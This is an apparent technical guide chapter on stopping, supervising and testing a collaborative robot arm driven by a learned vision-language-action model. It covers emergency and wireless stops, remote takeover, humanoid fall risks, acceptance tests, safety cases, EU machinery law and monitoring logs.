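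The controller must also detect when one channel has failed, because a second failure could disable the stop. It compares the two contacts at every press and blocks the restart if only one has opened. It also sends different test pulses down the two wires to detect whether they are touching inside a crushed cable.

Two working contacts never open at exactly the same time, so the controller's comparison of them needs some tolerance. Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device* gives a tolerance of 1 second for the two inputs from an enabling device. The arm should still stop as soon as either contact opens, and the tolerance should affect only the timing of the controller's fault report.

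This arrangement corresponds to category 3 in ISO 13849-1, which is unrelated to stop categories 0 to 2. The emergency stop needs only performance level c by default, but at the bench it shares its drives and brakes with the protective stop, so those parts must meet level d.

The failure rates of parts in a chain add up. If the button, the safety controller and the drives each have 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, each is within level d. Their combined rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is only level c. The designer therefore has to calculate the rate for the whole chain rather than rely on each part's label.

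### The three-position enabling device

A technician who teaches or tests the robot from within its reach depends on an enabling device, which lets the robot move only while the technician holds its switch lightly in the middle position.

With an ordinary two-position switch, the robot stops only if the person lets go. Many people instinctively grip harder when frightened, according to Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design*. A note in the US robot standard, quoted in *Operation of enabling switches*, refers to tests in which people either let go or held on tighter. Nobody can predict which a given person will do, so a three-position switch has an "off" position on each side of "on".

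When a technician squeezes the switch in fright and then relaxes, the switch passes back through its middle position. If the contact closed again there, the robot would restart while the technician was still in danger. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* explains that the contact stays open throughout this return. To re-enable the robot, the technician has to release the switch fully and press it to the middle again. IDEC says that robots normally need performance level d and category 3 for this function, because the technician is using it in place of a locked door.

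Releasing the button on a teach pendant can stop a robot without cutting its power. On Universal Robots' arms, releasing it in manual mode stops the movement but leaves the motors powered and the brakes off, according to the company's *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions*. The technician can resume quickly but must not treat the arm as switched off.

The enabling buttons on that pendant work only in manual mode. In automatic mode, the robot moves whether or not anyone is holding one. The worker at the illustrative bench needs both hands to receive parts in automatic mode, so an enabling device would not protect the worker during normal production.

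An enabling device also protects only the person holding it. If two technicians go inside, one could enable a movement that hits the other. Universal Robots supports only one external enabling device in addition to the pendant. If more people have to enter than the system has devices for, it is safer to lock off the power.

### Shared and wireless stops

With five benches, the designer must decide which robots each button stops. ISO calls this the span of control and expects it to cover the whole machine unless stopping everything would add hazards or needlessly affect production. Spans may overlap, so each bench could have its own button, and another at the supervisor's desk could stop all five. If two arms can reach the same worker, that worker's button should stop both.

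People should be able to tell what a button stops from its position or a simple picture, without reading instructions. A button on the post between two benches fails this test if it stops only the left bench.

A supervisor who walks between benches might carry a wireless stop control. The draft revision of IEC 62745, the standard for wireless operator controls, distinguishes an active stop, in which the handset sends a stop signal, from a passive stop, in which the machine stops because it no longer receives a valid signal. The passive stop halts the machine if the battery dies or the supervisor walks out of range.

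A passive stop takes effect only after the receiver has gone without a signal for a set time. If that time is 0.5 s, the arm can travel 0.5 m before it starts to stop, in addition to its normal stopping distance. A shorter wait reduces this distance, but harmless radio interference then stops the robot more often, which tempts people to bypass the system.

The draft also limits how often the receiver could mistake a corrupted message for a valid one. For a safety function, this hourly rate must be below 1% of the function's specified rate of dangerous failures. Suppose the specified rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour and the handset sends ten messages a second, or 36,000 an hour, to one receiver. Fewer than one message in 3.6 trillion may then contain an undetected error. An ordinary office wireless connection does not guarantee this, so the designer needs to add a safety protocol on top of it.

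A machine's only emergency stop is not allowed to be wireless, so each bench keeps its wired button, which needs no battery and is always in the same place. Voting on the IEC draft closed in February 2026, but the requirements could still change before publication.

### Taking over from a distance

Suppose the gripper jams and the supervisor takes control from a desk. The video arrives 0.3 s late, the supervisor needs 0.5 s to react, and the command takes 0.1 s to reach the robot. In the 0.9 s between the first sign of trouble and the arrival of the command, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 23 cm. At 0.05 m/s, a more reasonable speed for work near a clamp, it travels less than 5 cm.

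The robot's own safety functions have to stay active throughout. The supervisor's video shows where a person's hand was 0.3 s ago, so the scanner at the bench must still be able to stop the arm without waiting for the supervisor.

The arm should stop when the connection is lost and stay stopped when the connection returns. In the wireless draft, the IEC requires the receiver to ignore movement commands until it has received a neutral message, one that commands no hazardous movement. The operator then has to act deliberately, for example by letting go of a joystick and pushing it again. Without this rule, a supervisor still pushing the joystick when the link returned could drive the arm into a worker who had reached in to look. The same rule makes sense for a desk connected by cable.

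Conflicting commands from different people need a fixed order of priority. At the bench, a stop from anyone overrides a movement command from anyone else. Only one person or program can command movement at a time. A person at the bench can take control back from the desk, but someone at the desk needs the consent of the person at the bench to take control from them. If two people press different emergency stops, someone has to release both before the robot can restart.

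A lockable mode switch can enforce these rules. Universal Robots requires one with any enabling device. The table gives possible modes for the illustrative bench.

| Mode | Who or what commands movement | Speed limit | Condition for movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The VLA | 0.15 m/s near the worker, 1.0 m/s elsewhere | The safety functions detect no violation |
| Manual | A technician at the bench | 0.25 m/s | The technician holds the enabling device in the middle |
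| Remote | The supervisor at the desk | 0.05 m/s | The worker has stepped back and pressed a consent button, and the supervisor keeps holding a control |

Changing the mode should stop the arm and never start it. The screen at the bench should show the current mode, because a worker who thinks the VLA is in control may misinterpret the arm's movements when a remote supervisor is controlling it.

### When cutting the power causes harm

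The bench has a brake release for freeing a trapped hand, but a simple release can increase the force on the hand. The moving mass and the load together weigh about 167 N. If the release lets the arm sag so that all this weight rests on the hand, the force exceeds the 140 N limit for sustained contact. A better design either releases one joint at a time, chosen so that the arm swings away from the bench, or supports the arm's weight with a spring. Co-workers need to practise using the release, because a trapped person may not be able to explain it.

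A gripper that closes by spring force keeps hold of its part when the power is cut. One that needs electricity or air pressure to stay closed could drop its 2 kg part on someone's foot. ISO notes that some equipment, such as magnetic clamps, may have to keep running after an emergency stop so that it doesn't drop its load. But a gripper that can't open without power can trap a finger, so it needs its own manual release.

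### Robots that fall when they stop

A fixed arm is normally stable with its brakes on. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which reports for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, finds that a humanoid locked in a pose is not necessarily safe, because it can topple. The humanoids in its survey average 163 cm and 66 kg.

One proposed scheme classifies robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The right-hand column gives the main weakness of each response.

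| Level | Response | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power immediately | The robot collapses in any direction |
| 1 | Applies brakes to absorb its energy | It may topple like a plank |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space and cover its pinch points | It ignores who is nearby |
| 3 | Examines its surroundings and moves to a safe state | It needs working sensors, planning and power |
| 4 | Always works in poses from which a failure would endanger nobody | It may be unable to do some tasks |

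The levels are examples for a future classification, not descriptions of what particular makers do. In another fallback posture in the study, the robot stands almost motionless with both feet on the ground whenever someone comes near, positioned so that it would fall away from the person if it lost power.

A humanoid needs power to stand still, so standing still works like a category 2 stop. An emergency stop must end with the power off, so the robot first has to reach a posture that is stable without power, such as kneeling. It also needs a reserve battery in case the main supply has failed. This amounts to a category 1 stop that lasts a second or more instead of 0.3 s, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

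Having the robot kneel to stop also undermines the separation between the learned controller and the stop path. A robot needs its balance controller to kneel, and Prather and Keller include learned models among the methods that developers use for balance. If a learned model has to keep the robot upright while it stops, that model becomes part of the safety function. The designer could write a simpler conventional controller just for kneeling, but it would have to take over from any position the learned one might leave the robot in. Until someone shows that this handover works reliably, keeping the robot away from people is the more dependable safeguard.

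Performance levels do not cover cases where a humanoid trips over a cable even though every part works correctly. Prather and Keller argue that developers should also measure how often a robot keeps its balance or falls safely under realistic disturbances. They found no standard test methods for measuring this.

One suggested way to size the safe area is to take a circle with a radius equal to the robot's height and stretch it in the direction of travel. This covers only where the robot might land and leaves out people's movement, which the 5.4 m estimate for the illustrative humanoid includes.

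### The draft standard for balancing robots

ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots. The proposal appeared in 2025 to fill a gap in existing standards. According to MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around.

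According to ISO's *Robotics*, Part 1 will set requirements for the robot itself, and Part 2 will cover its integration into an application. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It would therefore not cover a humanoid that someone steers all the time, but it would probably cover one that works by itself and only occasionally needs a takeover. The draft also excludes places open to the public and dangerous loads such as molten metal.

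In June 2026, the draft was still at the committee stage, with experts commenting on the text. It has to pass further votes before publication, and manufacturers can't yet use it to show that a robot meets the law. But Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months and considers the standards far from ready.

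### An approved exit for each task

A robot sometimes has to stop working although nothing dangerous has happened, for example because a manager withdraws approval for a model version or the only trained supervisor goes home. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that designers should decide beforehand how a robot leaves each task when it loses permission to continue. Halting a physical action partway through may create a new risk.

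An open-source tool called RLSOK takes a simpler approach. Its developer's forum post, *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, explains that software can keep running after someone has revoked its approval. RLSOK checks the approval immediately before each command and withholds the command if the approval is no longer valid. This closes the gap, but withholding a command leaves the robot wherever it is, so a task that is unsafe to abandon halfway also needs a safe way to end.

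The table gives possible exits for the illustrative bench.

| What the arm is doing | Approved exit |
|---|---|
| Moving with an empty gripper | Stop in place |
| Carrying a bracket | Put it in the tray, then park |
| Holding a bracket that the worker has gripped | Stay still until the worker presses a button to release it, then park |
| Pushing a part into a fixture | Back out along the same path, then park |

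The exit should not depend on the model whose permission has just been withdrawn. A short written program could carry out these movements, under the same speed and distance limits as before. If a person or object blocks the way, the arm stops where it is and calls the supervisor. A protective stop or an emergency stop always overrides an exit, because waiting for the arm to put down a bracket could leave someone in danger for longer.

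Gill-Lakhowal notes that existing frameworks, including PackML, a set of standard machine states from the packaging industry, and ISA-88, a standard for batch production, may already define some exits. Designers still have to check that these cover every task. He also recommends recording who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors.

Some tasks may have no acceptable way to stop after a certain point. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a related rule for medical robots, that their authority to act should depend on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it and reverse or compensate for its effects, and on whether the possible harm is limited. The paper presents this as a concept that still needs testing. In a factory, the rule would mean that a robot may not begin an irreversible step, such as a cut, unless its permission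 is certain to last until the step is finished.

### Common design errors

| Design error | How it shows in use |
|---|---|
| The stop signal passes through the VLA's computer | Stopping distances vary, and grow when the computer is busy |
| The button has only one contact | Nothing seems wrong until the contact sticks and a press has no effect |
| Releasing the button restarts the robot | The arm moves while someone's hand is still on the button |
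| Old commands stay in memory after a stop | The arm jerks when work resumes |
| It is unclear which robot a button stops | In an emergency, a worker stops the neighbouring bench |
| A wireless stop looks the same whether or not it is connected | Someone presses a handset with a flat battery while another handset controls the robot |
| A stop cuts the power to the gripper | Parts fall, and workers become reluctant to press the button |
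| The brake release is behind the robot | A trapped worker has to wait for someone else |
| Workers use the emergency stop to end each shift | The brakes wear, and the arm takes longer to stop |

Workers will soon notice falling parts or a jerking arm, but a sticking contact or a slowly worsening brake can go unnoticed for months, until someone needs to stop the robot.

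## Testing the oversight and keeping it valid in use

The integrator has to stop the robot deliberately to find a sticking contact or a worn brake before someone depends on it. In acceptance tests, the integrator does this on the finished bench, with its real gripper, load and layout. Tests with people come last because the arm's stopping distance should be known before anyone practises stopping it.

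### Acceptance tests in order

For the physical tests, a short program replaces the VLA. The VLA might rarely produce the worst movement that the safety functions permit, but a program can send the arm straight at a dummy at full speed as often as the tester likes.

| Test | What the tester does | Pass criterion at the illustrative bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopping | Stops the outstretched arm as it moves downwards at 1.0 m/s with a 2 kg load, using the scanner and then the button | The arm is at rest within 0.4 s and 0.25 m every time |
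| 2. Contact | Drives the gripper and part onto a force and pressure sensor at 0.15 m/s | Both readings, plus the sensor's margin of error, stay within the limits for a clamped hand |
| 3. Faults | Bridges one of the button's two contacts, as if it had welded shut, and separately freezes the VLA's computer in mid-movement | The button still stops the arm within 0.25 m, and the bridged contact blocks the restart |
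| 4. Blocked sensors | Covers the scanner, and separately the cameras | Covering the scanner triggers a protective stop, and covering the cameras does not weaken the scanner's protection |
| 5. Lost connection | Unplugs the desk's network cable during remote control, then reconnects it while the supervisor is still pushing the joystick | The arm stops, and stays still after the reconnection |
| 6. Drills | Stages a stop or a trapped hand without warning | Someone acknowledges the call within 60 s and arrives within five minutes, and nobody restarts the arm with a dummy in the zone |

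The tester should use the worst result from the stopping test, not the average. Brakes can behave differently when warm, so the tester should repeat the test at the end of a shift. If the worst stop takes 0.45 s and 0.28 m, the separation distance at full speed rises from 1.09 m to 1.20 m, and the integrator has to enlarge the scanner's zone or slow the arm.

The contact test checks the model behind the speed limit. For a hand clamped at 0.15 m/s, the model predicts a force of about 127 N, below the 140 N limit. If the sensor reads 160 N, the tissue or the arm is stiffer than modelled. Force rises in proportion to speed, so the speed limit has to fall to about 0.13 m/s.

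The test with the network cable reflects a legal requirement in the European Union that neither losing nor regaining a connection leads to a hazardous situation. EU law also requires manufacturers to enable users, where applicable, to test the safety functions, and to supply any special equipment needed. An employer who can't repeat these tests should therefore ask the manufacturer for the means to do so.

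Drills need care to be both realistic and safe. The organiser could hide a dummy behind the clamp, trigger a protective stop and let the screen show that the fault has cleared. They would also secretly disconnect the restart command, so that the arm stays still even if the supervisor tries to restart it without looking behind the clamp. Workers should know that drills happen but not when, and some drills should take place on the night shift or with an agency worker at the bench.

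Even after 20 successful drills in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Drills can reveal an unworkable plan, but they can't show that a person is as reliable as a safety function.

### Why trouble-free running proves little

An employer might prefer to run the robot for a few months and see whether anything goes wrong. Suppose dangerous failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

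e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3 / T

Five hours without a dangerous failure, about the length of the motor-soldering trial, would show only that the rate of such failures is probably below 0.6 per hour.

Performance level d is a common target for collaborative applications, according to *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026). It requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one test bench running day and night. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

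A fleet of a thousand benches running continuously could collect the required hours in only 125 days, provided they all had the same model, gripper and kind of work. But if the developer released a new model every month, it would take about 4,100 benches to collect the hours before each version was replaced. The benches might also share a flaw that appears only in conditions none of them has operated in, such as low winter sun on the clamp.

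Trouble-free running hours are evidence that a safety function works only if someone would notice it failing. A stop circuit can fail without anyone noticing until somebody presses the button, so an employer learns more about it from monthly tests than from a year of trouble-free production. If the circuit fails on average once in a million hours and staff test it once a year, the average chance that it is in a failed state at any given moment is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 1 in 230. With a monthly test, it is about 1 in 2,700.

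### Evidence that can replace running time

Manufacturers can test parts much faster than anyone can test a whole robot. A machine can press a batch of stop buttons until they break to find B10D, the number of presses by which 10% of the buttons have failed dangerously. If B10D is 100,000 and workers press the button 50 times a year, the formula in ISO 13849-1 gives a mean time to dangerous failure of 100,000 / (0.1 × 50) = 20,000 years. In most designs, however, the standard limits the value designers may claim to 100 years for each channel.

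The calculation must also include the share of dangerous failures that the system detects and its resistance to faults that disable both channels at once, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains. If each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours and the controller detects 90% of these failures, each channel has one undetected dangerous failure in 10 million hours. But if the wires for both channels run through the same cable, a forklift that crushes it can disable both, however reliable each channel is.

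For a simple limiter, a machine-checked proof like Rashid's can cover cases that testing misses, and the acceptance tests help set the thresholds used in the proof. A proof that the arm always brakes at 0.9 m does not show that it will stop in time if the measured stopping distance means it must brake at 1.09 m.

Neither method suits the VLA, so the integrator has to test it on scenarios taken from the hazard analysis. The tester might give the worker gloves the colour of the brackets, leave a knife among the parts or have someone at the next bench call out a request. If the model never picks up the knife in 300 randomly varied scenes, the true rate at which it would do so in similar scenes is probably below 1%. A rate close to 1% would still be far too high if the knife could reach a person, so the limiter has to provide the protection, and the scenario tests help to improve the model.

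### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It keeps the different kinds of evidence together and exposes any gaps between them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim specify the model version, tasks, tools, operating conditions, lines of authority and acceptable risk. For the illustrative bench, it could be that bench 3, running model version 12 with the standard gripper and smooth-sided trays, exposes nobody to contact above the published limits. This claim depends on several narrower ones:

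- The arm stops before a person can walk into it at full speed. The evidence is the stopping test and the failure data for the scanner, controller and drives.
- Contact near the worker stays within the limits, even if the arm clamps a hand. The evidence is the force and pressure test.
- Nobody can restart the arm while a person is in the zone. The evidence is a test of the restart interlock, supported by the drills.
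- A trapped worker gets free quickly. The evidence is the drills with the brake release.

Two of these claims depend on the same scanner, so a single fault could undermine both. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering such shared causes of failure.

The University of York developed two methods for building these arguments. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. The other method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system in its surroundings. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), this includes identifying hazardous scenarios and planning what the system does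 outside its usual operating conditions. An unfamiliar part at the bench might take the robot outside those conditions.

AMLAS assumes that developers train the model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. This assumption fits a VLA that learned from recordings and then stays fixed reasonably well, but not one that keeps learning at the bench.

AMLAS takes a lot of work. It produces 34 items of evidence, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through them for one learned component of a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. An integrator who keeps the VLA outside the safety functions can concentrate on the limiter, and needs AMLAS mainly for learned parts with a safety role, such as a camera that detects people.

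Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe after 30 years of successful flying. People at a factory whose robot has run for a year without an accident could easily make the same mistake.

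Independent checking is a partial remedy. In the British nuclear industry, developers have to show that they engineered the system well, and someone independent has to check the finished software and the test programme. The factory could ask an engineer from another site to look for ways the argument might be false.

### A worked example and a living case

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (2020) uses a welding cell, based on a real one in the UK, in which an operator and a robot work together. Software generates a safety controller from the researchers' description of the process, its hazards and the possible responses. Other software verifies the controller against a mathematical model of the cell. The controller can detect a hazard, bring the process to a safe state and, in some circumstances, let the robot resume its task.

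The result is useful because it covers recovery as well as stopping, and unsafe restarts have killed people. But the guarantee applies only to the model of the cell. If a real light barrier responds later than it does in the model, only a physical test will reveal the delay.

A dynamic safety case uses measurements from the working robot to check whether its claims still hold. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* that practical applications remain scarce. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues for a similar approach, in which engineers update the safety argument after incidents and check it again for each robot body.

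At the bench, tracking stopping distance would be a good way to discover that the case is out of date before an accident happens. Suppose the distance grows from 0.25 m to 0.27 m over six months as the brakes wear. The claim about stopping is then no longer true at 1.0 m/s with the existing zone, and the employer should slow the arm until a technician replaces the brakes.

### When a change makes a new machine

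A change to the robot can invalidate the tests and the legal paperwork. A change the manufacturer foresaw or planned never counts as a substantial modification, so manufacturers can plan for new models they intend to release. The European Union expects the original risk assessment to cover software updates the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale. A sentence in the manual about "regular improvements" would be weak evidence of such planning.

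The table shows how these rules likely apply to the bench. No court has yet applied the law to a VLA.

| Change | Substantial modification? | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, same task | Probably not, if the existing limits still contain every movement | Scenarios, the failure detector's threshold, and 3,000 attended handovers |
| Gripper that the manufacturer's instructions allow | No, because the manufacturer foresaw it | Stopping, contact force and pressure, and grip after a power cut |
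| Stronger gripper that the instructions don't cover | Yes, if the extra risk calls for a protective device that involves altering the safety controls | The same, plus the new device |
| Trimming parts with a knife | Yes, if nobody planned for it and the new guard's interlock involves altering the safety controls | The whole risk assessment, the guard, its interlock, stopping and the drills |

A new gripper can matter more than a new AI model. Suppose it weighs 1 kg more than the old one and can lift 5 kg. The arm's mass in the contact formula rises from 9.5 kg to 13 kg, and the speed limit for a clamped hand falls from 0.17 m/s to 0.14 m/s. The existing cap of 0.15 m/s is then too high, even though the software hasn't changed.

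Whoever makes a substantial modification to a machine must reassess its conformity and take sole responsibility for declaring that it meets the requirements. Where several machines form one assembly, European Union rules don't require anyone to repeat tests on the machines that the change does not affect. For example, if bench 3 gets a knife, the other four benches don't need new force measurements. If the button at the supervisor's desk stops all five benches, though, someone should check that it still stops them all after the change.

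In April 2026, the European Commission explained that type-examination certificates issued under the old Directive stay valid until their expiry date. Where the new law adds requirements, a supplementary certificate can be limited to AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

A change that is not substantial can still make a robot dangerous. Directive 2009/104/EC, the EU's law on the use of work equipment, requires special inspections after events such as modification work or an accident if wear could make the equipment unsafe. An employer should therefore check which evidence the change affects before considering whether it legally creates a new machine.

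### Records the law requires

The European Union sets two retention periods in section 1.2.1 of Annex III. Every control system must keep, for five years after the upload, a log of the safety software versions uploaded since the machine was sold or first used and of data about any "intervention". Self-evolving machines whose safety functions depend on software must also record data on safety-related decisions, such as a machine-learning camera's decision that nobody is in the zone, and keep each record for a year after it is collected.

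In section 1.1.9, "intervention" refers to legitimate or illegitimate changes to software and hardware, not to a person stopping the robot, and it probably has the same meaning in the five-year rule. IBF Solutions reports that one of the chapters the Commission's expert group endorsed in November 2026 covers both section 1.1.9 and the five-year log, which suggests that the group treated the subjects together. On this reading, nobody has to keep a record of the supervisor's stops for five years.

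The retention rules also serve only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and they give workers no right to see what is retained. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of an imagined forklift driver whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The two trade unionists argue that responsibility must stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology, which is hard to enforce without such a record.

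The employer therefore needs its own log. For each stop at the bench, it should include:

- the time, the trigger, and the arm's speed and distance from the person
- the versions of the model and the safety settings
- the robot's camera images from a few seconds before and after
- when someone answered the call, what they checked and who authorised the restart.

All the devices need synchronised clocks. If the button's clock is half a second ahead of the scanner's, the log may show that a worker pressed the button after the contact when they pressed it before. The employer should also agree with workers on who may see the images. If managers use the log to rank workers by how often they stop production, workers will stop the robot less often.

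### Reading stops, near misses and interventions

The employer should calculate stops and interventions per 1,000 handovers, because counts are hard to interpret without knowing how much work was done. Small counts also vary by chance, so a drop from nine protective stops in one month to four in the next, with the same output, is not good evidence of improvement.

More protective stops could mean that the robot is moving towards the worker more often under a new model, that the worker has started to lean in, or that dust on the scanner is causing false detections. The camera images usually help to tell these apart. Reports of near misses are harder to interpret because they often rise when an employer stops blaming people for reporting them, so a bench with no reports for six months is worth visiting.

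A falling intervention rate can mean that the robot has improved or that the supervisor is no longer watching closely. The number of interventions is roughly the number of faults multiplied by the share the supervisor notices. Suppose the supervisor steps in 40 times in January and 20 times in June. If drills show that the supervisor notices 80% of staged faults in both months, real faults fell from about 50 to 25. If the share noticed fell to 40% by June, there were about 50 real faults in each month and the robot has not improved.

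Ten drills a month are too few to reliably distinguish an 80% success rate from a 40% one. Reviewing randomly chosen recordings of handovers that nobody interrupted gives a larger sample and reveals faults that no one thought to stage. Someone other than the supervisor who was on duty should do the review.

The time between a stop and a restart can be just as informative. If walking round the clamp and looking behind it takes 20 seconds, but the typical restart comes after four, the supervisor usually isn't looking.

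### Checklist for the bench

The intervals below are examples, and the manufacturer's instructions may call for shorter ones.

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Before the first shift | The bench has passed all six acceptance tests. The safety case gives the model version, gripper and parts in use. The supervisor and deputy have each completed a drill. |
| Every shift | The rota names a supervisor and a deputy who are present. The robot is running the approved model and safety settings. The scanner is clean, and nothing blocks the buttons or the brake release. |
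| Every month | Each button stops the right robot. The stopping distance at full speed and load is still within 0.25 m. Someone has run a drill at an unexpected time and compared the month's stops and interventions with earlier ones. |
| Every year | The contact forces are still within the limits. Every worker has practised using the brake release. An outsider has tried to find faults in the safety case. |
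| After a change | Someone has recorded whether it is a substantial modification and why. The integrator has repeated the affected tests, and the count of attended handovers has started again where the model or task is new. |
| After an unplanned contact | The bench stays stopped until someone has saved the log, spoken to the worker and reopened the risk assessment. |

### Signs of oversight on paper only

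- The supervisor on the rota is also running another line, or is on holiday.
- Workers can't say which robot their button stops.
- The monthly forms show exactly the same stopping distance every time.
- The safety case describes a model that the robot stopped using in spring.
- Drills take place only on weekday mornings, and everyone knows the date.
- The last person who stopped the robot had to explain the lost output to a manager.
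- Nobody can remember a supervisor ever refusing a restart.
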